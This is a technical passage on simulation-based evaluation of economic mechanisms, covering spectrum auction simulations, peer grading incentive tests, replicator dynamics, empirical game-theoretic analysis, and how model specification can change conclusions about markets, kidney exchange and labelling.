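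Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, built a simulator to find out how other auction rules would have performed. Its inputs included the FCC's published interference constraints and 1,813 eligible stations. The main unknown was how much each station valued staying on the air. They used an existing model of these values, which drew on cash flows and past station sales, and their own model, fitted to bids that the FCC released two years after the auction. They assumed that stations bid truthfully and considered only the current round.

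Most comparisons used 50 randomly drawn sets of station values, and every design was run on the same 50. The pairing was slightly imperfect because the program that checked whether a station would fit had a 60-second limit, so small differences in computer speed could occasionally change a result.

They measured the total paid to stations and the total value of the stations that left the air. The table gives the average ratio of each measure to the same measure in an auction that started at the final clearing target, the number of channels the FCC eventually cleared, and otherwise followed the FCC's rules.

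| Change to the auction | Cost, existing model | Cost, bid-based model | Value lost, existing model | Value lost, bid-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganise only the UHF channels and leave VHF alone | 1.23 | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Reach the final target in four stages, as the FCC did | 1.50 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Give every station the same opening price | Nearly 1.5 | 0.88 | About 1.25 | 0.94 |

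The FCC needed to clear only UHF channels, but including the VHF channels gave it more ways to fit stations in. Including them complicated the auction but saved money under both models, as long as stations still bid straightforwardly. Replacing the FCC's custom program for fitting stations into channels with the best off-the-shelf alternative would have raised average costs by 22% to 45%.

The four stages came from the FCC's method of choosing how much spectrum to clear. The FCC began with an ambitious target, provisionally bought the rights needed to meet it, and tried again with a lower target if mobile carriers would not cover the cost. Newman and colleagues propose holding the sale to carriers first and stopping the purchase as soon as its cost exceeds the revenue. In simulations that reorganised only UHF channels, this came within about 1% of an auction that started with the right target.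 In the real auction's first stage, the purchase took a month and its cost reached $86 billion, and carriers then offered only $23 billion.

The final experiments by Newman and colleagues took more than 60 years of processor time. The comparison with and without VHF channels, which covered 200 simulated auctions, took just over one year. At that rate, a grid of 100,000 settings with 50 auctions each would take about 25,000 years, so the researchers had to choose their comparisons carefully.

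### When the model itself changes the answer

The effect of opening prices on cost depends on the valuation model. The FCC offered less to stations with small audiences, expecting them to accept less, and more to stations that were hard to fit in. Giving every station the same opening price would have raised costs by nearly half under the existing model and lowered them by 12% under the bid-based one.

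Newman and colleagues varied the settings of a single valuation model. They had assumed that a UHF station would value a place in the upper VHF band at about two thirds of its UHF value and a place in the lower band at about one third. They then tried lower and higher fractions, and removed the random variation around them. The estimated saving from including VHF channels ranged from 14% to 26%, but none of the conclusions they retested changed substantially.

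One of these tests compared the FCC's opening prices with prices based only on audience size. The audience-based prices cost between 0.93 and 0.98 times as much in all four versions of the model. In the original version the ratio was 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across 50 pairs. That gives a standard error of about 0.027, so the saving could be due to chance. The reduction in lost value was much clearer, with a ratio of 0.94 and a standard error of about 0.011. A designer who saw only these results could reasonably have concluded that the FCC's pricing rule was a mistake, whatever the exact settings.

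A sweep covers uncertainty about a model's parameter values but not about its form. Rules of behaviour are particularly hard to include because they are not points on a scale. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) finds variance-based methods inadequate when some of a model's operations are optional or depend on others. In peer grading, for example, a parameter for how far students shift their reports towards the class average has no meaning for students who report honestly. A researcher can repeat the whole analysis under several models, as Newman and colleagues did with station values, but this covers only models that somebody has built.

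## Testing incentives with simulated strategic behaviour

The agents in most of the simulations so far reported their signals honestly. This isolates how well a mechanism measures quality, but doesn't show whether a student could earn more by misreporting. To find out, a researcher has to give some agents dishonest strategies. The researcher can write the strategies by hand, let the agents learn which strategies earn the most, or solve for an equilibrium among a set of candidate strategies.

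### Switching one student's strategy

Burrell and Schoenebeck wrote six strategies by hand. They chose simple rules because they thought students were unlikely to compute the best possible manipulation. The table shows what each rule produces in a class where the average true score is 7.

| Strategy | Rule | Report after seeing a 4 | Report after seeing a 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report all 10s | Ignore the essay and write 10 | 10 | 10 |
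| Revert to the prior | Ignore the essay and write the class average | 7 | 7 |
| Hedge | Go halfway from the signal to 7, then round | 6 | 8 |
| Merge signals | Use only 0, 3, 6, 7 and 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Add noise | Add a random number with a standard deviation of 1 | Usually 3 to 5 | Usually 8 to 10 |
| Fix bias | Correct in the right direction by a guessed amount | 3, for a generous grader who guesses 1 | 8, for the same grader |

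Each run starts with a class of 100 students, some of whom already follow one of these strategies while the rest are honest. The program pays everyone, picks an honest student at random, rewrites that student's reports according to the strategy, and pays everyone again. Both rounds of payment use the same random seed, a technique called common random numbers, so nothing else changes. The outcome is the number of places the student gains in the class ranking by payment. Burrell and Schoenebeck averaged this over 100 runs for each strategy and each number of strategic students, from 10 to 90 in steps of ten.

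Students had strong reasons to misreport under plain MSE, model-based MSE and output agreement. Hedging brought them a large average gain, which varied little from run to run and hardly depended on how many classmates were also hedging. Under the KL version of model-based pairing, the average gain from any strategy was essentially never positive. The H² version resisted most strategies, but when most of the class reported 10, an honest student did better by doing the same. MSE and output agreement had the same weakness.

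Adding noise never helped. Correcting bias made little difference, probably because the students knew the direction of their bias but had to guess its size. With the actual and guessed sizes drawn from the same distribution, a correction lowers the average squared bias only from 1 to about 0.73, before rounding.

The test measures one student's incentive to switch, not what happens after others notice and switch too. In any one run, all the strategic students use the same strategy, though Burrell and Schoenebeck acknowledge that real classes would be more mixed.

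### Why hedging pays

Suppose a grader takes one draw per essay, has no bias, and knows that true scores average 7. The hedging rule treats this prior knowledge as if it were ten earlier trials with seven successes. A signal of s adds ten more trials with s successes, so the estimated success rate is (7 + s)/20. Multiplying by 10 gives the best estimate of the true score:

$$E[\text{true score} \mid s] = \frac{7+s}{2}$$

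This result holds for a beta distribution of true scores, but the simulation draws them from a binomial distribution. The difference is small except at the ends of the scale. With binomial scores, the best estimate after a 4 is 5.5, as the formula predicts, but after a 10 it is about 8.8 instead of the predicted 8.5.

Under MSE, a student who reports r alongside three classmates whose reports average m pays a penalty of 9/16 × (r − m)². If the classmates are honest and unbiased, the student expects m to equal the true score on average, so the expected penalty is

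$$\tfrac{9}{16}\left[\left(r - \tfrac{7+s}{2}\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m \mid s)\right]$$

The student cannot affect the variance term, and the squared term is smallest when r is halfway between the signal and 7. If the student sees a 4, reporting it honestly adds 1.27 to the expected penalty, while reporting a 5 or 6 adds 0.14. With four one-draw graders per essay, hedging cuts the student's average penalty over all essays by about 30%, from 1.42 to 0.99.

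Hedging also makes the student's reports more accurate, reducing their average squared error against the true score from 1.89 to about 1.12. It does harm when the whole class hedges, because the consensus then moves towards 7 as well. An essay that deserves a 4 gets about 5.5, and the grades separate good work from bad less clearly.

### The trade-off with measurement integrity

Model-based pairing removes much of the reason to hedge because its formula already makes the adjustment. In the KL version, the payment to a pair of graders is

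$$1 + \ln JP(x,y) - JP(x',y')$$

where x and y are their reports on a shared essay, and x′ and y′ are their reports on two different essays. JP(x, y) equals P(y|x)/P(y), so the logarithm scores the first grader's report as a forecast of the second grader's. A report of 4 already counts as a forecast of something nearer 7. If the statistical model is right and the peer is honest, the honest report gives the best forecast, and the average penalty is the same whatever the grader writes.

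The formula also discourages graders from writing 10 every time. With the settings in the main experiment, JP(10, 10) is about 6 before any correction for bias. Two graders who do this therefore receive 1 + ln 6, or about 2.8, for agreeing on the shared essay, and lose 6 for agreeing on the others.

Burrell and Schoenebeck plotted measurement integrity against robustness and found that the mechanisms that measured quality best were among the easiest to exploit. Model-based pairing had the best balance of the two properties. They call the trade-off "apparent" because they observed it among the mechanisms they tried but did not prove it.

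The trade-off follows partly from the definition of quality. In the main experiment, quality is closeness to the true score, and hedging brings reports closer to it. Even an expert who knew every true score and penalised students for their squared error would reward hedging, so a mechanism that tracked squared error perfectly could not also resist hedging. The definition cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the trade-off persisted when quality was measured by effort, and hedging takes no extra effort.

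They also invented several mechanisms to try to escape the trade-off, but none improved much on the existing ones. One added a bonus of 0.1 × (r − 7)² to model-based MSE for reports far from the average. A short calculation suggests why this was not enough. If the estimated true score came only from other graders, the bonus would move a one-draw grader's best report from 50% of the way between 7 and the signal to 56%. A coefficient of 0.5 would make honesty best for that grader, but a careful grader, whose best estimate is already about 75% of the way, would then gain by exaggerating, so no single coefficient suits both.

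Strategic reporting can also change which mechanism measures effort best. When 40 of 100 students hedged, the H² version of model-based pairing arguably did better than model-based MSE, which did best when all students were honest. Attempts to fix bias had little effect on either mechanism. A ranking based on honest agents may therefore be wrong for a class that has learned to hedge.

A theorem in *PeerBTS* (Lyon, Lev and Mattei, 2026) gives firmer evidence of a conflict, between honesty and effort, in the related problem of peer selection. There, reviewers compete for the same places as the people they review, as at many computer science conferences. If reviewers' own chances of selection never depend on the reviews they write, they have no reason to lie, but they also have no reason to read carefully. Lyon and colleagues conclude that a mechanism that receives only reviews cannot reward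 both honesty and effort, and they propose also asking reviewers to predict one another's opinions.

The argument does not carry over directly to peer grading, where students earn separate credit for grading. Lyon and colleagues also extend the argument to mechanisms in which honesty is only an equilibrium, but this extension assumes that each reviewer's opinion is unrelated to the others'. Peer prediction depends on correlation between those opinions, which is how it can reward effort using reports alone.

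### Strategies that spread through a population

A deviation test looks at a single switch. Replicator dynamics, a model borrowed from evolutionary biology, follows the whole population as successful strategies become more common. If x_k is the share of agents using strategy k, U(k, x) is that strategy's expected payoff and A(x) is the population's average payoff, then the share changes at the rate

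$$\dot{x}_k = x_k\,\big(U(k,x) - A(x)\big)$$

Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes used the replicator equation to study how often a population ends up honest in *Measuring Performance of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (2016). The set of starting points that lead to honesty is its basin of attraction, and they treat a larger basin as a sign of a more robust mechanism.

One of their examples has two equally common types of task. Graders correctly see a 0 on 80% of type-0 tasks and a 1 on 90% of type-1 tasks. Two honest graders therefore agree 75% of the time, and an honest grader sees a 1 on 55% of tasks. Suppose everyone either reports honestly or always reports 1. If h is the honest share, the expected payoffs under output agreement are

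$$U(\text{honest}) = 0.75h + 0.55(1-h), \qquad U(\text{always 1}) = 0.55h + (1-h)$$

Honest graders earn more than the others only when h, the honest share of the population, exceeds 0.45/0.65, or about 69%. If 60% of the population starts out honest, honest graders earn 0.67 and the others earn 0.73, so honesty dies out even though it is an equilibrium.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism for two-answer tasks subtracts the agreement expected between different tasks from the agreement on the same task. An honest pair then earns 0.75 − 0.505 = 0.245 on average, and anyone who always reports 1 earns nothing. Honest reporting spreads to the whole population from any starting share above zero. Shnayder and colleagues found the same when they also allowed graders who always report 0.

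To use more realistic signals, they fitted models to 325,523 peer assessments from 17 large online courses. The assessments covered 104 questions, each with at least 100 assessments and between two and five possible scores. For each combination of question and mechanism, they drew 100 random starting populations and counted how many became honest. The strategies included always giving the same score, shifting every score up or down, and merging neighbouring scores.

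The correlated agreement mechanism, which the total variation version of Φ-divergence pairing reproduces, was among the most robust. Output agreement and an early peer prediction method were much less stable. The logarithmic peer truth serum, which compares a report's frequency among a task's graders with its frequency overall, also did well in an idealised version with unlimited graders per task, but worse with three, a more realistic number for a course.

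A basin's size depends on which strategies the program includes. In a three-score example, honesty had a smaller basin when the alternatives were to shift scores up or down than when they were to merge scores. The size also depends on how the program treats ties. In another example, correlated agreement paid exactly as much for merging two scores as for honesty. Shnayder and colleagues had slightly reduced the payoff of dishonest strategies that still require looking at the work, which broke such ties in favour of honesty. They argue that an honest report is simpler once a grader has done the reading. This is plausible, but students already in the habit of merging scores would lose almost nothing by continuing.

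The starting populations are also artificial. A random draw from eight strategies gives honesty an average share of one eighth, so a basin covering 80% of starting points doesn't mean a real class has an 80% chance of becoming honest. The signal models come from submitted reports, which Shnayder and colleagues had to treat as honest. Because the equation multiplies by x_k, a strategy that starts with no users never gains any.

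Replicator dynamics also leaves out chance, because it models an infinite population that responds to expected payoffs, while a student sees only a few actual payoffs. If careful grading often earns less than careless grading by chance, students may learn slowly or learn the wrong lesson. Burrell and Schoenebeck conjecture that learning agents would best learn to be honest under mechanisms that balance measurement integrity and robustness, but they leave testing this to future work.

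### Agents that learn from their own rewards

Reinforcement learning gives each agent its own experience. In Q-learning, a common version, an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new situation s′, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

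Here α is the learning rate and β is the weight on future rewards. If the old estimate is 5, the reward is 8, the best estimate in the new situation is 6, α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × (8 + 5.4 − 5) = 5.84. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

*Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets* (Yamamoto and Hayashi, 2025) uses Q-learning to compare five reputation systems in a simulated market. In it, 2,000 sellers offer industrial data to 2,000 buyers, who cannot check its quality before paying. Sellers learn whether to emphasise price, quality, trust or a mixture, and buyers learn whether to look for price, quality or trust. Of the five systems, PeerTrust produced the closest match between price and quality, and it kept a few sellers from dominating the market.

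This is a limited test of incentives. None of the sellers' four options involves faking a reputation, so the agents could not have discovered that kind of fraud. The formula for a seller's reward includes the buyer's satisfaction as well as profit, so a seller would be less drawn to making money by disappointing buyers than one who cared only about profit. Yamamoto and Hayashi derived the weights in the buyers' utility from the behaviour of 500 users of Kaggle, a data science competition site, treating votes for datasets as stand-ins for purchases.

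Learning agents are more informative when they choose basic actions, because they can combine these actions into strategies that nobody wrote. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2020 example in which Q-learning sellers repeatedly set prices. Without communicating, they learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any seller who undercut the others. A designer who had scripted only "charge the competitive price" and "undercut slightly" would have missed this behaviour.

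In peer grading, the equivalent would be to let agents choose any score after any signal. If they learned to exploit the mechanism, the designer would know that trial and error can find the exploit. If they did not, the mechanism might be robust, or the learning rule might be poor or the run too short. A long run may instead find exploits that students would not, because simulated agents may practise for thousands of terms while a student grades perhaps ten assignments.

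### Solving a game built from simulations

Agents that learn may take a long time to reach an equilibrium, or never reach one. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, the researcher instead simulates every combination of a few strategies, records the average payoffs in a table, and computes an equilibrium of the game that the table defines. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, argue that agent-based models are too flexible without this kind of analysis, because a modeller can produce almost any outcome by choosing how the agents behave.

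Their running example is a series of auctions in which three bidders compete for three items, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each strategy is to bid a fixed percentage of what the next item would add to the bidder's total value. They ran 10,000 simulations of each combination of strategies. With only two strategies, bidding 50% and bidding 70%, the payoffs are as follows.

| The other two bidders | Payoff from bidding 50% | Payoff from bidding 70% |
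|---|---|---|
| Both bid 50% | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| One bids 50%, one bids 70% | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| Both bid 70% | 29.9 | 22.0 |

Bidding 50% is better in every row, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to bid 50%. The next step is to look for a strategy outside the table that does better against this equilibrium. A bidder who switches to 30% while the others stay at 50% earns 36.9, a gain of just 0.1. But once 30% is added to the table, it is the better choice whatever mixture of 30% and 50% the others use, so the new equilibrium is for everyone to bid 30%. Each bidder then earns 51.5, about 40% more than before, mostly at the seller's expense.

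The gain of 0.1 is so small that sampling error could have reversed its sign, and the table would then show equilibria at both 50% and 30%. Wellman and colleagues demonstrate this problem in a similar auction. They found many false equilibria with 100 simulations per combination, and these steadily disappeared as the sample grew to 1,000.

The researcher repeatedly solves the game and adds strategies until no new strategy brings a worthwhile gain. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) recommends starting with the most obvious strategies and using each solution to choose the next ones to try. The double oracle method adds each player's best response to the current equilibrium. Policy-space response oracles, a framework from 2017, uses deep reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses in games too complicated to search directly.

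The order in which a researcher adds strategies can be misleading. Wellman and colleagues give a game with four strategies in which the gain from deviating rises from 3 to 4 to 5 as the first three are added one by one, then drops to zero when the last is added. By this measure, a researcher who stopped after three strategies would be further from an equilibrium than after one. The double oracle method would have found the fourth strategy immediately.

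The same cycle can be worked out by hand for MSE. If everyone is honest, a one-draw grader's best response is to report about halfway between 7 and the signal. If everyone hedges halfway, classmates' reports are centred halfway between 7 and the true score, so the best response is to go only a quarter of the way from 7 to the signal. The best response to that is to go an eighth of the way, and so on until everyone writes 7 for every essay. The deviation test detects the first step, but the equilibrium analysis shows that the cycle ends in grades with no information in them. Students would not necessarily go that far, especially over a single term.

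Designers have used this kind of analysis to test changes to a mechanism. Wellman and colleagues describe a competition in which trading programs managed simulated supply chains and bought far too many parts early on. To find out whether a higher storage charge would prevent this overbuying, researchers solved a separate game for each of several charges. Higher charges reduced it, but no reasonable charge eliminated it. Keeping the traders' strategies fixed would not have answered the question, because the charge was meant to change those strategies.

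For a class of 100 interchangeable students with seven strategies (honesty and the six scripted ones), the table would have about 1.7 billion combinations. One approximation replaces the class with a four-player game, which has only 210. To calculate a player's payoff, the researcher treats that player as one student and each of the other three as 33 classmates who all use the same strategy. The approximation can be inaccurate in principle, though Wellman and colleagues report good results for some natural games, including financial markets with up to 216 agents.

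### When no tested strategy gains

It is tempting to conclude from the deviation test that the KL version of model-based pairing is robust. The conclusion holds only if no untested strategy gains. Let X be the set of strategies in the program and S the set of all strategies available to a student. For fixed behaviour by everyone else,

$$\max_{s \in X}\,\text{gain}(s) \;\le\; \max_{s \in S}\,\text{gain}(s)$$

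because adding options can never lower the maximum. The largest gain in a test is therefore a lower bound on what manipulation can earn. A large positive gain shows that a mechanism is vulnerable within the model, but a gain of zero or less doesn't rule out a profitable strategy elsewhere.

Even the lower bound is an estimate. If the estimated gains from six useless strategies had independent errors, each with a standard error of one place in the ranking, the best strategy would appear to gain about 1.3 places on average. A researcher who finds a small gain should rerun the winning strategy with new random numbers.

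The KL version has at least one gap of this kind. Burrell and Schoenebeck set every grader's reliability to the value for a careful grader, so the formula treats a report of 4 as a forecast that a peer will report 4.75. That is about right for a grader who takes three draws. A careless grader who takes one draw and sees a 4 should expect an honest peer's report to average 5.5, which is the forecast implied by a report of 5. Writing 5 instead of 4 raises the logarithmic part of this grader's payment by about 0.23 on average and does not raise the penalty, if the grader and peers are unbiased and there is no correction for bias.

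The deviation test could easily miss this because it picks honest students at random and averages careless graders with careful ones, who would lose by shading their reports. A student who knows they skimmed can choose to shade only when it helps them. Another experiment would be needed to establish how much this would improve their rank in the full simulation, where the mechanism also estimates biases.

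A researcher can search much more thoroughly under plain MSE or output agreement, because the payment for an essay depends only on the reports for that essay. With eleven possible signals and eleven possible reports, the researcher can estimate the expected payment for each of the 121 combinations, then choose the best report for each signal. Apart from sampling error, this finds the best rule against a given class, out of about 285 billion fixed rules for turning signals into reports. Such a search is harder for model-based mechanisms, because a student's reports on other essays affect the bias estimate.

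Such a search covers only one student acting alone on a numerical signal. Friends who agree on scores in advance, or students who recognise a classmate's essay, have information that the simulated graders lack. A researcher would have to add that information to the model before any of these methods could test how students might use it.

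## Errors that enter when every detail must be specified

Simulated students cannot use information that the program never gave them, and the same limit applies to everything else about a simulated class. Anything the researcher leaves out is absent, and anything the researcher puts in may affect the result. Burrell and Schoenebeck acknowledge that having to specify a complete model may limit how far their results generalise. Applied to rankings of mechanisms, the worry amounts to this argument:

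1. A simulated result depends on the full specification of the model.
2. The available data fit many different specifications.
3. Mechanisms may rank differently under specifications that fit the data equally well.
4. A ranking found under one specification is therefore not known to hold in the world.

Exact results depend on small details. In Burrell and Schoenebeck's simulated class, the program adds a grader's bias to the essay's true score and caps the sum at 10. A grader who is two points too generous therefore sees a 10, with no random error, in every essay that deserves an 8 or more. These essays make up 38% of the total, and this grader's effort makes no difference on any of them. Rankings are less sensitive than exact results because many details affect every mechanism alike. For example, replacing e² with another cost of effort moves all the budgets together. Burrell also sees an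 advantage in committing to one setting, because this can reveal features that drive the results and that a generic model would hide, such as the scarcity of data in peer grading.

Data are least able to show which specification is right when the models include latent variables, such as effort. A talented worker at half effort can produce the same record of right and wrong answers as a weaker one at full effort, so models with different assumptions about effort can fit that record equally well. Data can still rule out some specifications, including one common model of workers' errors.

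The simulated spectrum auctions show that the ranking of two auction designs can depend on how station values are modeled. Equal opening prices raised costs under one model and lowered them under the other. But not every ranking changed, since including the VHF channels saved money under both models.

This argument shows only that a result is not known to hold, which is weaker than showing that it is probably wrong, and the same could be said of most results in social science. The argument becomes a serious objection to a particular result when somebody can name another specification that is at least as plausible and reverses the result. Researchers have done this for markets, kidney exchange, data labelling and peer grading.

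### Random traders in a convenient market

*Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) describes two kinds of random trader in Gode and Sunder's 1993 experiment on the continuous double auction. One kind offered any price up to a fixed maximum, even if it would lose money. The other kind was constrained never to trade at a loss, and these traders came close to full efficiency.

Efficiency does not measure whether traders deal at the equilibrium price. For that, economists use a convergence coefficient, which Niu and Parsons define as

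$$\alpha = 100\sqrt{\frac{(p_1-P)^2+\cdots+(p_n-P)^2}{n\,P^2}}$$

where P is the equilibrium price and p₁ to pₙ are the prices of the n trades. A lower value means that prices are closer to equilibrium.

The constrained traders' prices also seemed to approach equilibrium. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten objected in 1997 that this might be an artefact. According to *Econophysics* (2009), they argued that the chosen demand imposed constraints that could explain the result without the market's rules.

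A small invented market shows how this can happen. Five buyers each value a unit at 150, and five sellers each have a cost of 50. The program repeatedly picks a buyer and a seller. The buyer bids a random amount between 0 and 150, the seller asks a random amount between 50 and 200, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Any price from 50 to 150 balances supply and demand, and the average price is 100, the middle of that range. Taking 100 as the equilibrium gives an α of about 20.

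Adding five more sellers with the same cost leaves ten sellers competing for five buyers, so the equilibrium price falls to 50. Random offers do not respond to competition, so the average price is still 100, and α rises to about 108. Efficiency is 100% in both markets once every buyer has traded, because each trade creates a total profit of 100 whatever the price. A researcher who simulated only the balanced market might conclude that random traders find the equilibrium price.

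*Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) outlines Cliff's analysis, which generalizes the point. The prices at which constrained random traders can deal depend on where the range of bids overlaps the range of asks, and the supply and demand curves determine both ranges. A modeler can choose curves that put the average price exactly at equilibrium, but with flat curves, like those in the example, prices do not converge on it. Cliff then added a simple learning rule, and the resulting traders behaved much more like people in such markets.

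The finding about efficiency has held up better than the one about prices, but it has limits. *Time Matters* (2021) reports that random traders were less efficient than humans when supply and demand were asymmetric. This shortfall cannot occur in the invented market, where all trades are equally valuable, but it can occur when a buyer with a low value takes a unit that someone else valued more. Gode and Sunder also noted that profit dispersion, which compares individual traders' profits with what they would earn at equilibrium, was worse for the random traders than for people.

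### Patients who are hard to match

In kidney exchange, a patient has a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. Two such pairs can swap if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient, and three pairs can swap in a circle. Hospitals usually carry out all the operations in a swap at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. This makes large circles impractical. A chain begins with a donor who has no patient in the exchange. That donor gives to one pair's patient, the pair's donor gives to another patient, and so on. The operations in a chain can be spread over months, because every pair receives a kidney before it gives one.

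Saidman and colleagues simulated pools of patient-donor pairs in 2006, drawing blood types and immune sensitivity from figures for the wider patient population. About one patient in ten was highly sensitised, meaning their immune system would reject most donors' kidneys. In large pools like these, swaps among two or three pairs achieve nearly all the possible transplants, so long chains seem to add few.

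Real kidney exchange pools contained far more highly sensitised patients than simulated pools did. Patients who are easy to match find a kidney and leave, while the others accumulate. Some hospitals also arranged the easy swaps themselves and sent only the difficult cases to the exchange. *The Need for (Long) Chains in Kidney Exchange* (Ashlagi, Gamarnik and colleagues, 2012) showed that long chains substantially increase the number of transplants in such pools, and that they help highly sensitised patients without harming the others.

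A rough calculation shows why the mix of patients matters. Suppose a pool has 100 pairs, and a random donor suits an easy-to-match patient with probability 0.5 and a hard-to-match one with probability 0.02. In a two-way swap, each pair's donor must suit the other pair's patient. If only ten of the 100 patients are hard to match, each can expect about 90 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.9 possible swaps. If 90 are hard to match, each can expect about 0.14.

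A chain avoids the double coincidence because its latest donor only has to suit somebody who is still waiting. Even after all the easy patients have left, a donor will suit 90 × 0.02 = 1.8 of the remaining patients on average. Chains therefore help most in the kind of pool that the simulation did not produce.

Simulating more pools would not have corrected this error, because every pool came from the same unrepresentative population. A parameter sweep would have helped only if someone had thought to raise the share of sensitised patients well above its level in the general population. The program drew each pool afresh, so it left out the effects of the pool's history.

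### Workers who are better at one answer

Theoretical work on data labelling often assumes that a worker has the same chance of being right on every task. Burrell tested this on seven sets of real labels for tasks with two possible answers, such as judging the sentiment of tweets or deciding whether a photograph shows a certain kind of bird.

Burrell measured the gap between each worker's accuracy on tasks where one answer was correct and on tasks where the other was, then took the median gap across workers. To find out how large a gap would appear by chance, Burrell shuffled the correct answers among the tasks 999 times and recalculated the median each time. In five of the seven data sets, the real median was larger than all the shuffled ones, which gives a p-value of 0.001. The other two had p-values of 0.006 and 0.020.

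The size of the effect varied widely. The median gap was 41 percentage points for the bird photographs, compared with 6 in a typical shuffle, and 38 points for one set of tweets, compared with 10. For sentences from film reviews it was only 6.5 points, compared with 4.9. Constant accuracy is implausible in all seven data sets, but it may be a harmless approximation for the film reviews.

The error model can change which mechanism looks better. Suppose the two answers are equally common. A steady worker is right 75% of the time on both kinds of task. A lopsided worker is right 95% of the time on one kind and 50% on the other, or 72.5% overall, so a good mechanism should pay the steady worker slightly more. The table shows their average rewards when their peers are right 95% of the time on one kind of task and 55% on the other, a gap close to those for birds and tweets.

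| Payment rule and peers | Steady worker | Lopsided worker |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement, all peers better at the same answer as the lopsided worker | 0.625 | 0.703 |
| Output agreement, half the peers better at each answer | 0.625 | 0.613 |
| Agreement minus chance agreement, either kind of peers | 0.125 | 0.113 |

If accuracy were constant, output agreement and the rule that subtracts chance agreement would both rank workers correctly on average. Output agreement would do so with less random variation because it has no penalty term, so a simulation that assumed constant accuracy would favour it. But when all the peers are biased in the same direction, output agreement pays the less accurate worker more, and only the rule that subtracts chance agreement ranks workers correctly.

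A researcher cannot determine from the median gap which row of the table applies. Burrell points out that a large gap need not mean that one answer is easier for everybody, since workers may differ in which answer they get right more often. Two specifications can therefore match the same published statistic but give opposite results in the comparison. A researcher who had the individual labels could check which answer each worker gets right more often.

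Burrell concludes that no single set of assumptions describes all seven data sets, so replacing constant accuracy with one better model would not solve the problem either. In three of the data sets, the best-fitting model made accuracy depend only on the worker and the correct answer. In three others, tasks with the same correct answer also differed in difficulty. For the seventh, Burrell's two criteria for choosing a model disagreed.

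### Cues missing from the program

Burrell and Schoenebeck's model has no graders who go by an essay's spelling or length, and leaving out such cues can make peer prediction look better than it is. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* gives an example. Half the essays are good, and 80% of the good essays and 20% of the bad ones are well written. Half of all essays are long, regardless of quality. Graders who judge quality are right 70% of the time, graders who judge the writing are right 90% of the time, and everyone can tell whether an essay is long.

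The following figures come from those probabilities.

| What everyone judges | How often two graders agree | Reward after subtracting chance agreement | How often one grader's report matches the essay's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Writing | 82% | 0.32 | 74% |
| Quality | 58% | 0.08 | 70% |

If graders in a simulation can only judge quality or guess, the mechanism appears to work, because judging quality earns 0.08 and guessing earns nothing. If they can also judge the writing, they can all earn four times as much by doing so, probably with less effort.

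The graders don't need to coordinate either. If everyone else judges quality, a single grader who judges the writing will agree with a peer 0.74 × 0.7 + 0.26 × 0.3 = 59.6% of the time, slightly more often than a grader who judges quality. So if judging the writing is easier, careful reading is not an equilibrium in this example.

This does harm when the course combines many grades, even though the last column shows that one grader's view of the writing predicts quality slightly better than one grader's view of quality. Errors in judging quality are independent, so they tend to cancel out, and the combined grade becomes very accurate. Graders who judge the writing share an error, because a fifth of the essays are good but badly written or bad but well written, so adding more graders can't raise the accuracy above 80%.

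*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* proves a general version of the problem. For any mechanism that uses only the graders' reports and no information about how signals are distributed, there is some situation in which everyone would be better off reporting an easily observed cue than making the effort to judge quality. This is because the mechanism receives only numbers, with no indication of whether they describe the argument or the spelling. The theorem does not establish that every class has such a cue, or that students would find it.

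*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* proposes asking graders to give their own view and to predict what less careful graders would report. This lets the mechanism distinguish careful judgements from careless ones, provided that careful graders know what careless ones believe. That assumption is plausible for spelling, since anyone who reads an essay closely will notice its spelling mistakes, but it must also hold for whatever shortcuts the students actually use.

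### A comparison settled by arithmetic

Two seemingly neutral settings, the number of possible grades and the number of essays per student, can decide a comparison before any simulated student grades anything. The clearest case is the Determinant-based Mutual Information (DMI) mechanism, which pays everyone in the simulated class zero unless the researcher changes the set-up.

DMI splits the essays that two students both graded into two blocks and multiplies the determinants of the two blocks' tables. The rows of each table stand for one student's possible grades, the columns stand for the other's, and each cell counts how often that pair of grades occurred. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, writes each block's table as a sum with one term per essay:

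$$M = \sum_{t} e(a_t)\,e(b_t)^{\top}$$

Here a_t and b_t are the two students' grades for essay t, and e(x) is a column vector with a 1 in the position of grade x and zeros elsewhere.

Each term in the sum is a table with a single 1 in it, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is 1. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so with four essays in two blocks of two, each block's table has a rank of at most 2. An 11-by-11 matrix has a nonzero determinant only if its rank is 11, so both determinants are zero and so is the payment. Dividing the essays unevenly does not help, since even four essays in one block give a rank of at most 4.

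The same thing happens on a smaller scale with three possible grades and two essays. If both students give the first essay a 1 and the second a 3, the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and its determinant is zero because the middle row is empty. The students agreed perfectly and earned nothing.

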